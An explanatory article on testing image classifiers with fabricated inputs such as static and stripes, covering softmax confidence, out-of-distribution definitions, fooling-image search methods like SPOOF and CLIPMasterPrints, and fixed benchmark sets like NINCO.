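# Testing image classifiers with fabricated inputs outside their training data

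## What fabricated inputs test, and the terms needed

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "lion" or "baseball", with a number for how strongly it favours that label. Its developers train it on labelled photographs and then measure its accuracy on other, similar photographs. This accuracy figure doesn't measure how the classifier handles fabricated inputs, which are images made or altered for the test that a person can tell are artificial, such as static, stripes or an obvious fake. The tester feeds the classifier these images and records whether it still returns a label with near certainty.

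Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, reported static that a neural network labelled a lion with more than 99% confidence. Newer designs fail in the same way. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, ran a similar experiment on ViT-B/16, a network that had learned from ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A search program started from random pixels and kept whichever changes raised the network's score for some category. The results were dense noise, and the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 99.49%. (ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, so this is evidence about a well-studied type of network and not about the newest systems.)

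In both experiments, a search had selected the static. Unselected noise can also produce high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a small handwritten-digit classifier, and the classifier's average confidence was 91%.

All of this is consistent with a high accuracy score on photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a safety claim holds only within the context in which a system will operate. A failing camera can take a classifier out of that context without anyone intending it.

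### How a picture becomes a confidence figure

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each label on its list. This score is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

probability of label i = exp(logit i) / [exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit K)]

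where K is the number of labels. Every result is positive and together they add up to one. Confidence is the probability that comes out for the chosen label or, in an experiment that aims at a particular label, for that target.

A classifier with three labels, lion, baseball and safety pin, might assign a picture logits of 8, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 2,980.96, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 2,991.07. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 99.66% for lion, 0.25% for baseball and 0.09% for safety pin.

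Subtracting 100 from each logit leaves −92, −98 and −99, which would be very low scores if they measured how well each label fits. But the subtraction shrinks every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so lion again gets 99.66%. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* calls this property shift invariance, meaning that only the differences between logits matter. Lion leads baseball by 6 in both cases, so it is about 403 times as probable (e to the power 6) in both. Confidence therefore measures only how well a label fits compared with the others on the list, and doesn't indicate whether any of them fits.

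Ordinary training does not correct this, because the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right label, and that probability depends on the same differences. A developer can make the overall level of the logits matter by adding a fourth option, "none of these", with its logit fixed at 0. With logits of 8, 2 and 1, lion then still gets 99.63% of the probability, while with −92, −98 and −99, practically all of it goes to "none of these". Scoring each label independently has a similar effect. Either change helps only if the network produces low logits for static. If the lion logit for static is 8, "none of these" gets very little probability.

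*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) notes that developers can always train a network on an "other" category but cannot show it every kind of unknown object. What a learned "other" category covers therefore depends on the examples they happen to collect.

Softmax makes the probabilities add up to one, but it doesn't by itself make any of them high. With 1,000 equal logits, each label gets 0.1%. For one label to reach 50% against 999 equal rivals, its logit must exceed theirs by about 6.9, and for 99% by about 11.5. Some label always ranks highest because the list of labels is fixed, and because softmax uses exponentials, a moderately larger lead turns a 50% probability into near certainty. A network gives static such a lead because of what it learned.

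Although confidence is misleading when read alone, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it still tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. If one picks a real digit and a noise image at random, their digit classifier assigns the digit the higher confidence about 90% of the time. Confidence is therefore useful for sorting images, but it falls far short of a guarantee about any single image.

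### Inside and outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the kinds of image that the training examples came from and how often each kind occurs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind that never or almost never occurs in this distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work had not formally defined the term, so they defined it in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for programs that detect such inputs. Roughly, a second source of images and labels is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region of possible image-label pairs where the training distribution has none. Their example is a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier.

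The definition leaves open what makes two images the same "kind". If the test is content, a bicycle is OOD for a classifier whose list has no bicycle, while a blurred photograph of a listed dog is in-distribution. Researchers call it semantic shift when new categories appear, and covariate shift when lighting, style or image quality changes but the categories stay the same. As an example of covariate shift, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives a system that encounters familiar objects at night. Most work on OOD detection uses content as the test, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), though some also counts changes in appearance.

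The dispute hardly matters for static, which shows nothing on the list and looks like nothing in the training set. It matters much more for other fabricated inputs, such as a crude computer drawing of a dog. The drawing is plainly artificial and may look unlike any training photograph, but "dog" is still a good answer. A tester who classifies it as OOD and counts every confident label as a failure will mark correct answers wrong.

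Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near and far. For a classifier trained to recognize certain dog breeds, a photograph of another breed is a near input because its content is new but it looks much like the training photographs. Noise is a far input. *COOkeD* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining near inputs by semantic shift alone and far inputs by semantic shift plus a marked change in appearance.

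The division between near and far inputs is not consistent. For a classifier with ten categories of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by content, putting pictures of other objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. For the 1,000 varied categories of ImageNet, they judged sorting by meaning too ambiguous and grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. This put OpenImage-O, a set of everyday photographs, in the far group, but *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) lists it as near. When difficulty defines the groups, the finding that near inputs are harder to detect is true by construction. A test report is clearer if it says what the images show instead of relying on "near" or "far".

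Inputs far from the training data can still get confident labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a classifier of small photographs in 100 categories. Its average confidence was 56% on unrelated photographs of scenes and 77% on random noise, so it was more confident on the inputs that look stranger to a person. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tried simple synthetic images on a range of OOD detectors, which are rules that give each input a familiarity score and reject those that fall below a threshold. Many detectors did poorly on these images, which were supposed to be easy, including some that did well on natural photographs. Good results on photographs of unlisted objects therefore do not necessarily carry over to fabricated inputs, which is perhaps the best reason to test with them.

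### Four kinds of image that are easy to confuse

A fooling image is an image in which people recognise no object but to which a classifier gives a label with high confidence. The lion made of static is one. No label on the list is right for it, and *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such images have no coherent label at all and so have no place in ordinary training on labelled examples. (There is a way round this. Gupta and colleagues did train on fooling images, by putting them in an extra category of their own.)

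An adversarial example is a recognisable picture that somebody has changed slightly, often invisibly, until a classifier labels it wrongly. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a hammerhead shark that a network labels a scuba diver after nearly invisible changes to the pixels. The picture still has a correct label, which anybody who knows sharks can give.

Bendale and Boult proposed a defence that compares an image's pattern of scores with the typical pattern for the chosen label and rejects the image if the two are too far apart. A fooling image tends to be far from the typical pattern, because the search that produced it raised one score without adjusting the related scores to match. An adversarial example can be close to it. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that their method would miss an image of a hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white shark, because the two categories have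 similar patterns. A defence's good result on one kind of image is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on the other.

Another type of test input is a natural photograph of an unlisted object. The photograph is unaltered and people can easily see what it shows, but the classifier's list has no label for it, so the classifier picks the nearest one. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, the classifier labels a photograph of rocks as a baseball. These photographs are harder to use than they seem, because a listed object may be in the background, and a classifier that names that object is correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several popular OOD test sets. In one set, made up of photographs of places, 59.5% of the images checked showed something on the ImageNet list.

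Realistic fakes are a separate problem. A generated portrait that passes for a photograph is meant to deceive people into thinking it records a real person. A classifier that labels it "face" has still described its content correctly. Detecting the fake requires a test of where the image came from.

Fabricated-input tests mainly use fooling images, which have no right answer. They also include obvious fakes that do have one, such as a drawing of a dog, or a face with a pencilled-on beard shown to an age checker. They exclude adversarial examples, whose alterations are too slight for people to notice, and realistic fakes, which may deceive people. Natural photographs of objects that aren't among the classifier's labels are useful for comparison.

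The definition includes human recognition because nothing else supplies the right answer. A photograph in an ordinary test set has a label to mark the classifier against. A searched image has only the label that the search targeted, and a search for high confidence can in principle produce a decent picture of the target. Some of the images in the 2014 work did resemble their target once a viewer knew what it was. If people see a starfish in a picture, then "starfish" at 99% is a success. The failure is a gap between what people see and what the classifier reports, so measuring only the classifier is not enough to show it. Gupta and colleagues call their images unrecognisable but report no experiment in which people looked at them. Their assumption is fair for near-empty canvases, but much less so for images patterned with stripes and repeated shapes.

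### The steps of a test

The order below matters mostly because each step fixes something that would be tempting to adjust after seeing the results of the next.

1. Choose the failure that matters. For a camera on a production line this may be a confident label on a frame of sensor noise, and for an age check an adult verdict on a child in an obvious disguise. The tester should also settle what ought to happen instead. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention a call for human help, a move to a safe state, and abstention, which means declining to give a label.

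2. Make or choose the images. A search against the classifier shows how bad the failure can get when somebody goes looking for it. A fixed set shows how often the failure occurs on images of a stated kind, and lets the tester compare several classifiers on equal terms.

3. Check what people see, and do it before telling them what the classifier reported. A viewer who has heard the word "starfish" will find the starfish.

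4. Score the classifier on the images that pass this check, and on real photographs too. A system that rejects everything would get full marks on static and be of no use to anyone.

5. Diagnose. A high score on static shows that the failure exists but not where it comes from. The softmax arithmetic permits it, and the cause may lie in the training images, in the features that the network picked up from them, or in how the surrounding software prepares the picture.

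6. Try a remedy that fits the diagnosis, for instance a detector in front of the classifier, or retraining.

7. Test again, with new images as well as the old ones. A remedy can amount to memorising the first batch. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the final layer of three networks with fooling images as an extra category, and then ran their own search method afresh with up to three times as many tries per image, it regained high confidence against all three.

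## Searching for meaningless images that a classifier accepts

A search program can produce fooling images using only the classifier's score, without any information about what a lion or a safety pin looks like.

### The steps of a search

SPOOF, which Gupta and colleagues published in December 2025, is about the simplest search that works:

1. Choose a target class, such as "safety pin".
2. Choose a starting image. SPOOF starts from an entirely black canvas.
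3. Change something. The program picks a pixel at random, then one of that pixel's three colour values (red, green or blue), and replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Query the classifier, which means running it on the changed image and reading off the probability of the target.
5. Keep the change if that probability went up, and undo it if not.
6. Go back to step 3 until the query budget runs out. SPOOF's usual budget is 50,000 queries for each target.

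Suppose the classifier gives the black canvas a score of 0.020% for "safety pin", and adding one red dot raises it to 0.021%. The program keeps the dot. It then tries a green dot, which lowers the score, so it removes that one. No single dot changes the score much, but the program tries tens of thousands of them.

Programmers call this hill climbing, because the program accepts only upward steps. It can get stuck at a point where no single change helps, even if two changes together would.

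SPOOF is also a black-box search, meaning that it uses only the classifier's output. But it needs the target's probability at every step, including the early steps when the target ranks far down the list. If a service returned only its top label, SPOOF couldn't tell which changes raised that probability.

### Static, patterns and gradients

Search methods differ mostly in how they change the image. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, and the choice greatly affected both the images and their scores.

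Direct encoding treats the image as a list of pixel values and changes those values one by one. For ImageNet, the list had 196,608 numbers (256 by 256 pixels with three numbers each), and the search began with random noise. Each number initially had a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations. The images look like television static throughout the search.

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The search changes the network and then uses it to draw the picture, so one change can alter the whole image. If the network passes the horizontal position through a bell-shaped curve, the left and right halves mirror each other. If it passes the vertical position through a sine wave, the picture repeats from top to bottom. Users of the website PicBreeder had used CPPNs to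 breed pictures of recognisable objects by repeatedly picking the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a classifier doing the picking would also produce recognisable objects, but it mostly produced stripes, grids and blobs.

Gradient ascent is a white-box method because it needs the network's weights. The tester uses them to calculate, for all pixel values at once, how much a slight increase in each would raise the probability of the target class. The program then shifts every value a little in the direction that raises the probability, and recalculates. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of ImageNet's photographs plus faint noise and reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognisable.

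They also tried gradient ascent with regularization. Shrinking the pixel values slightly towards the average at each step made the pictures more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With added blurring and smaller steps, the pictures for many classes never reached 99% confidence, though some became clearer. The search settings therefore help determine whether the output is a fooling image or a poor picture of the target.

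For direct encoding and CPPNs, the 2014 experiments used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. It keeps an archive with one champion image for each class. At each step it copies a random champion, mutates the copy and queries the classifier once, which gives a probability for every class. The new image replaces the champion of any class for which it scores higher. An image evolved from the starfish champion can therefore become the champion for baseball. Closely related classes often end up with related images, and in one run a single type of image scored well for three kinds of lizard. Because each query scores an image for every class, the usual budget figure for MAP-Elites is the total number of queries divided by the number of classes.

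### The results from 2014

LeNet, a small classifier trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, was the easier of the two networks to fool. With direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to find static that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN images took only a few generations. Some of the patterns loosely resembled parts of the digits. Images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

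AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, was harder to fool. CPPN images reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the 1,000 classes after 5,000 generations. Directly encoded images reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 of the classes they included static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. A typical CPPN image therefore scored about as high as a typical photograph that AlexNet labelled correctly.

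The CPPN search did badly on dogs and cats, producing images that the network classified with low confidence. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that ImageNet has many breeds, so the network was trained on far more images of dogs and cats than of, say, cars, and may have learned them better. The second is that an image that scores well for one breed of spaniel tends to score well for the others, and softmax then splits the probability among them. The experiment can't distinguish between them. If the softmax explanation is right, the low confidence isn't evidence that the network handles strange images of dogs any better.

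Many CPPN images repeat one motif. Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to see whether the repetition mattered. In many images the confidence dropped a little, so the extra copies had added slightly to a score that the remaining copies kept high. The researchers concluded that the network relies more on local features than on an object's overall structure, since a network that had learned the structure should be less confident in an image with a dozen pairs of fox ears.

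### How the budget changes the result

The 2014 figures seem to show that static is a poor way to fool an ImageNet classifier. Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiments and then gave every method the same 50,000 queries per class. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the widely used ResNet-50 from 2015, and one transformer, ViT-B/16. The convolutional networks build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches and compares them all with one another. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

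| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN patterns | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN patterns | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The 2,000 and 8,000 queries are the original budgets, and on AlexNet they give medians close to those of 2014. At 8,000 queries AlexNet looks fairly resistant to static. At 50,000 the median is 99.91%, which is higher than for CPPN patterns with the same number of queries. Nothing about AlexNet changed between the two runs. (The longer runs also used a larger population, 1,000 images where the original had 400, so the number of queries isn't quite the only difference.)

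How hard a network seems to fool also depends on the search method. In the two 50,000-query rows for evolution, ResNet-50 appears the hardest to fool, with medians around 80%. SPOOF, a simpler program, reaches 98.02% on it with the same budget. A tester who had tried only the evolutionary methods would have overestimated ResNet-50's resistance.

A failed search is weak evidence of safety because it shows only that one method, with one starting point and one budget, did not find a fooling image. A successful search is much stronger evidence that the classifier can be fooled, because anyone can run the classifier on the image again.

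It helps to plot confidence against the number of queries. On ViT-B/16, SPOOF's median confidence passed 95% after about 13,700 queries, so most of the queries added only the last few percentage points. If the curve is still rising when the queries run out, the final figure is only a lower bound. A flat curve is better, but a hill climber's curve may be flat only because the program is stuck.

With the same number of queries per class on AlexNet, SPOOF took 12 minutes for all 1,000 classes on an Nvidia H200 processor, while the CPPN search took nearly 74 hours. SPOOF was faster almost entirely because it has no population to manage and no patterns to draw.

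### What the success rate and the pixel count measure

Gupta and colleagues also report a success rate, which they define as the fraction of target classes "successfully fooled" within the budget. They don't state how confident the classifier must be for a class to count as fooled, but their results imply that low confidence can be enough. With direct encoding at 8,000 queries on ResNet-50, the success rate was 81.34% and the median confidence was 28.67%. Half the classes were at or below that median, and fewer than 19% of all classes counted as failures, so at least 31% of all classes must have counted as fooled at a confidence of 28.67% or less.

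A class most likely counts as a success as soon as its label ranks first. With 1,000 labels, that can in principle happen at a confidence barely above 0.1%. The classifier is still wrong in such a case, but fooling images are worrying because the classifier is nearly certain of its answer. A system that ignored labels below 50% confidence would reject many images that merely rank first.

The two definitions of success give very different rates. The 2014 search with direct encoding reached 99% confidence for 45 of 1,000 classes, or 4.5%. When Gupta and colleagues repeated that search on AlexNet, its success rate by their measure was 65.40%. A success rate is useful only when reported with its threshold, and reporting the shares of classes above 50%, 90% and 99% would be more useful still.

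Medians can also be misleading, because they don't show how low the bottom half of the classes scores. SPOOF's median on AlexNet is 96.85%, but its mean is 75.42%. If half the classes score above 96.85%, the other half must average only about 51% to 54%. On ResNet-50 the mean is 79.53%, which puts the lower half at about 60%. The mean (99.41%) and the median agree only on ViT-B/16, so that is the only model on which SPOOF works for practically every class. SPOOF's mean on AlexNet is also clearly lower than the 93.76% that direct encoding averaged with the same budget.

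SPOOF reportedly changes few pixels in its starting canvas. The median share of pixels changed, called the pixel change ratio, was 2.35% for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16. In a 224 by 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, that is about 1,179, 627 and 1,816 pixels.

The published algorithm counts each accepted change to a single colour value. A pixel has three of these, so the image has 150,528 values in all. If the percentages are shares of that total, the counts become roughly 3,537, 1,882 and 5,449 changed values. The paper defines the ratio by pixels, so the smaller pixel counts are the natural reading, but the algorithm leaves some doubt. It could also count the same value twice if the program returned to it. A tester can avoid both problems by comparing the finished image with the canvas and counting the pixels that differ.

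By either count, nearly all of the canvas stays black, though the share is lower for small images. For LeNet's digits, SPOOF reached 99.68% confidence by changing 21.08% of the canvas, or about 165 of 784 pixels.

Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 "arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier", a description that was already out of date in 2025. They also conclude that it is the easiest of the three networks to fool. This holds for SPOOF and direct encoding, but AlexNet gave CPPN patterns higher median confidence than ViT-B/16 did. One transformer and two convolutional networks are too few to show that transformers in general are easier to fool, because the three also differ in size and training.

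### The same search on newer networks

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, provides better evidence about recent networks. The team ran nearly the same search on OpenCLIP and DINOv3. Both are encoders, which turn an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

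OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, a 2021 vision-language model that embeds both images and text. It can classify images without further training. The user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a safety pin", and the predicted label is the one whose caption is most similar to the image. DINOv3, from 2025, handles only images, so the target for each class was the average embedding of 50 real photographs.

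The search started from a white canvas and kept a change if it raised the similarity to the target. It could change each colour value only once. A search succeeded if the target ranked first among 1,000 candidates, which happened for 94.1% of ImageNet classes with OpenCLIP and 85.8% with DINOv3. The search changed about 440 of the 150,528 colour values (0.29%) for OpenCLIP and about 920 (0.61%) for DINOv3. The OpenCLIP images had an average similarity of 0.33 to their captions, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes.

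Ranking first is a weaker result than 99% confidence, since the top result may be only slightly ahead of the next. But ranking first is what matters in an image search engine, which shows whatever ranks highest.

The SPOOK experiments include a control that any test of this kind should copy. For each target, Gupta and colleagues made another image with the same number of changed values, but chose their positions and colours at random. The target came first for 0.1% of these images, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 candidates. The high scores therefore depend on how the changes are selected, since a random scatter of dots on a white canvas does not produce them.

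Across three sizes of DINOv3, the success rate fell from 96.5% for the smallest to 72.5% for the largest. Larger encoders may be harder to fool, or they may just need more queries, as AlexNet did with static. The experiment used the same 50,000 queries for all three sizes.

The starting canvas mattered a great deal. In the SPOOF experiments, black worked best, white was a little slower and random noise was worst. With OpenCLIP, however, white gave 94.1%, black 35.3% and random noise 0.1%, so a tester who tried only black would have badly underestimated the problem. Noisy images can still fool a classifier, because direct encoding also starts from noise and fools ViT-B/16. A few hundred accepted dots can dominate an empty canvas but have little effect on a noisy one, where a search has to be able to change the whole image.

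### Whether the images survive copying, cropping and a change of network

SPOOK images usually fail after JPEG compression or slight cropping. On a sample of 64 targets, saving the image as an ordinary JPEG (quality 75) cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1% for OpenCLIP and from 82.8% to zero for DINOv3. Cropping to the central 90% reduced the rate to 4.7% for both models.

Testers should save search results in a lossless format, because JPEG compression can make the failure disappear. Many deployed services also compress or resize uploads, so a failure found without that processing may not occur in them. A fair test applies the same processing to each changed image before querying the classifier, so that the search keeps only changes that still work afterward. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar in 2014 when they averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops and mirror images of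 each picture. Their images had to score well in several positions, and CPPN patterns could still do so.

Some CPPN images that fool one network also fool others, so a tester can sometimes reuse images built on one network to test another. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested each on the images evolved on the other. On average, both networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both did so with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. Networks with different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a deeper network of the time, to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet on 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet.

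SPOOK images rarely transfer between networks. DINOv3 ranked the target class first for only 0.6% of those made for OpenCLIP, and even between two versions of OpenCLIP that use different patch sizes, the rates were 1.1% and 0.4%. CPPN images may transfer better because, unlike the dots in SPOOK images, they often contain a fragment of the real object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, which any network trained on baseballs may have learned. This is a guess, because the two sets of experiments also used different networks.

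An image made for one network may well fail on another, but a search that can query several networks can still defeat a defence that requires them all to agree. Nguyen and colleagues searched against three networks at once, using the average of their confidences as the score. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median was 65.2%.

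### One image that matches many captions

A fooling image for a classifier normally has one target, but with models that match images and text, a single image can outscore real photographs for dozens of captions. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for such images by changing the score in the query step to the image's lowest similarity to any of the target captions. The score therefore rises only when the image becomes a better match for the caption it fits worst.

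They looked for an image in three ways:

- Gradient descent on the pixels started from a random image and took 1,000 steps. (It is the same method as gradient ascent, with the sign of the score reversed.)
- A black-box search worked on the compressed code from which part of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, can reconstruct a picture. This reduced the problem from 338,688 colour values to 7,056 numbers. It ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates, or roughly 558,000 scored images.
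- A restricted gradient search started from an existing picture and could move each colour value by at most 15 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The first targets were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. CLIP gave the real paintings similarities between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The image from unrestricted gradient descent scored 0.54 or 0.55 with each of the ten targets, the image from the restricted search scored 0.45 to 0.49, and the black-box image scored 0.32 to 0.38.

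Such scores are possible because CLIP places images and text in somewhat different regions of its embedding space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Even a well-matched photograph and caption score only about 0.3. Freiberger and colleagues reasoned that an image unlike any photograph might get closer to the captions than photographs do, and the results fit this.

Freiberger and colleagues counted how many of the 1,250 validation photographs from the 25 targeted ImageNet classes scored lower with their own label than the fooling image did. The image made by gradient descent outscored 99.92% of them, all but one, and the black-box image outscored 97.92%. On the 975 classes that weren't targeted, the two images outscored an average of 87.3% and 74.02% of the photographs, respectively. This is partly because many ImageNet classes are closely related. When they made an image for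 half of the subtypes of "dog" or "musical instrument", it scored almost as well on most of the other half.

Images from the restricted search also scored above the average for real photographs on BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that match images and text. A version of CLIP built on ResNet networks was somewhat more resistant, and fooling images scored about the same as real photographs. Freiberger and colleagues point out that someone could plant one such image in a picture library and have it come up first for a wide range of search terms.

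The images from the restricted search are a borderline case for this kind of test. They look like ordinary pictures with some visible blemishes, so people recognise something in them, but nothing that fits the captions. That makes them closer to adversarial examples than to fooling images. The random-looking images from gradient descent fully qualify as fooling images.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, deliberately work in that borderline region. Their search also uses gradients but starts from a picture of sunflowers. Its score combines the average similarity to all the captions with two penalties. One is for uneven similarities and serves the same purpose as the lowest-similarity rule in CLIPMasterPrints. The other is for colour values outside a set range, to keep the picture looking natural.

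With the best range, the average similarity to the ten painting titles was nearly 0.66, and the highest score was 0.709, for the "Mona Lisa". Chen and colleagues report a 42.7% improvement on the painting titles, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers, because going from about 0.3 for a real painting to 0.66 would more than double the score. They describe the pictures as clear but report no test with viewers. The method needs the model's weights, so the results don't show what an outsider could do with queries alone.

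Chen and colleagues found a check for such images that needs little computation. Turning the images grey lowered their similarity by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original photographs. A rule based on this drop separated altered images from originals with 91% accuracy. That figure is probably optimistic, because they tuned the rule's two thresholds on the score distributions of the same images they used to evaluate it. They acknowledge that the rule may not work for other attacks, especially where altered and original images have similar scores. An attacker who knew about the check could also include the grey version in the search's score. Chen and colleagues argue that this would make high scores harder to reach, but they did not run that search.

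## Choosing a fixed set of fabricated test images

A search fits its images to one network, and many of them don't have the same effect on other networks. To compare several classifiers, or one classifier before and after retraining, a tester needs images that don't depend on any of them. The tester makes or collects a fixed set once, saves the files, and runs every classifier on all of them. Each image needs only one query per classifier, while a search needs thousands. The tester also states what the set contains, so another tester can check a result such as "3% of the striped images got a confident label".

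A fixed set cannot show a classifier's worst case. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 400 noise images, its failure rate on that kind of noise is probably below about 0.75%, the usual 95% bound for no failures in 400 tries. But this bound applies only to images generated by the same program. For instance, a fixed set of dotted canvases would contain only random dots, which almost never fooled the networks in the SPOOK experiments. It would leave out the selected dot patterns, which usually fooled them.

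### Noise, flat colours and patterns

A short program can draw thousands of these images, and nobody disputes the right answer, because they contain no object. Bitterwolf and colleagues published recipes for 17 such "unit tests", each with 400 images:

- Four kinds of noise. Three set each colour value at random, and the fourth shuffles the pixels of a real photograph, which keeps its colours and destroys its shapes.
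- Four kinds of flat colour: black, white, a random grey and a random colour.
- Four kinds of stripes, from three broad bands to 20 narrow ones.
- Four kinds of smooth pattern, made by blurring noise or shuffled pixels.
- Blobs, made by blurring random dots and turning everything below a brightness cutoff black.

A covered lens or a failed camera can produce a flat frame, so some of these images could turn up in ordinary use.

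Bitterwolf and colleagues grade a detector by setting its threshold so that it accepts 95% of real ImageNet photographs, then measuring the share of test images it accepts. This share is called the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR95. A detector fails a unit test if its FPR95 is above 10%, meaning it accepts more than 40 of the 400 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend counting failed tests instead of averaging, because an average could hide a serious failure such as a 20% error rate on flat colours.

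Three of the weaker detectors on these tests (Mahalanobis distance, a variant called relative Mahalanobis, and ViM) use the network's internal features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the logits. Each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A simpler detector, which uses the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of each class, failed several tests on only seven networks.

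Small differences between test images can change the result. On a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network from 2022) pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, ViM accepted 0.5% of the flat images in random colours but every flat image in black, white or grey. A tester who used only random colours would have missed this failure. On a ConvNeXt without the extra training, plain confidence rejected all the flat images but accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes.

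The 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so they are practically the same picture once the software has resized them. A score of 100% on black is therefore one real failure counted 400 times. It shows much less about the range of inputs that cause failures than a score of 60.5% on 400 different sets of stripes.

### Clean photographs for comparison

A detector that accepts many fabricated images may be bad at artificial images in particular or at anything unfamiliar. Natural photographs of objects outside the classifier's classes help to distinguish these cases, provided that they show no object from those classes. To check how often public test sets meet this condition for ImageNet, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of 12 sets, ignoring the unclear ones.

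| Test set | What it contains | Images showing a listed object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | Categories far from ImageNet's list in a dictionary tree | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard half | Categories close to the list in the same tree | 41.6% |
| COOD | Filtered categories from ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
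| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Random categories from ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | Categories in the 2010 ImageNet contest but not the 2012 one | 26.9% |
| Textures | Objects with 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that a ResNet-50 labelled confidently | 20.2% |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping categories | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Everyday photographs | 4.9% |
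| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Some categories overlap directly with the list. Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay", and the largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom". Other listed objects appear in images by accident. A photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, and images in the "striped" category of Textures often show a zebra.

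These images set a minimum error rate. Since 59.5% of the Places sample contains listed objects, a perfect detector that accepted 95% of images with such objects would accept about 57% of the sample, and the benchmark would count every one as an error. Better networks make more of these errors because they recognise more of the listed objects. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently identified the oranges in the background, which the benchmark counted as an error. A ResNet-50 labelled the same picture a squirrel monkey, but the benchmark marked it right because its confidence was low. For a strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the recorded false positives contained a listed object.

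Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean set called NINCO, for No ImageNet Class Objects. It has 5,879 photographs in 64 categories, 35 of which come from Species. They started with the categories and consulted dictionary definitions, the biological classification on the nature website iNaturalist, and Wikipedia. They excluded a category if it matched any word in an ImageNet label, even loosely. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the label includes "orangutan", although the scientific name beside it refers only to the Bornean species.

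After that they looked at every photograph themselves instead of hiring annotators. They removed a photograph if a listed object was even partly visible, if they couldn't decide, or if the expected object was missing (wildlife collections have many pictures of tracks and remains). Nobody can keep 1,000 labels in mind, so the screen showed a vision transformer's top five labels for each photograph. This is sensible, but it may make reviewers better at spotting objects this transformer recognises than ones it misses.

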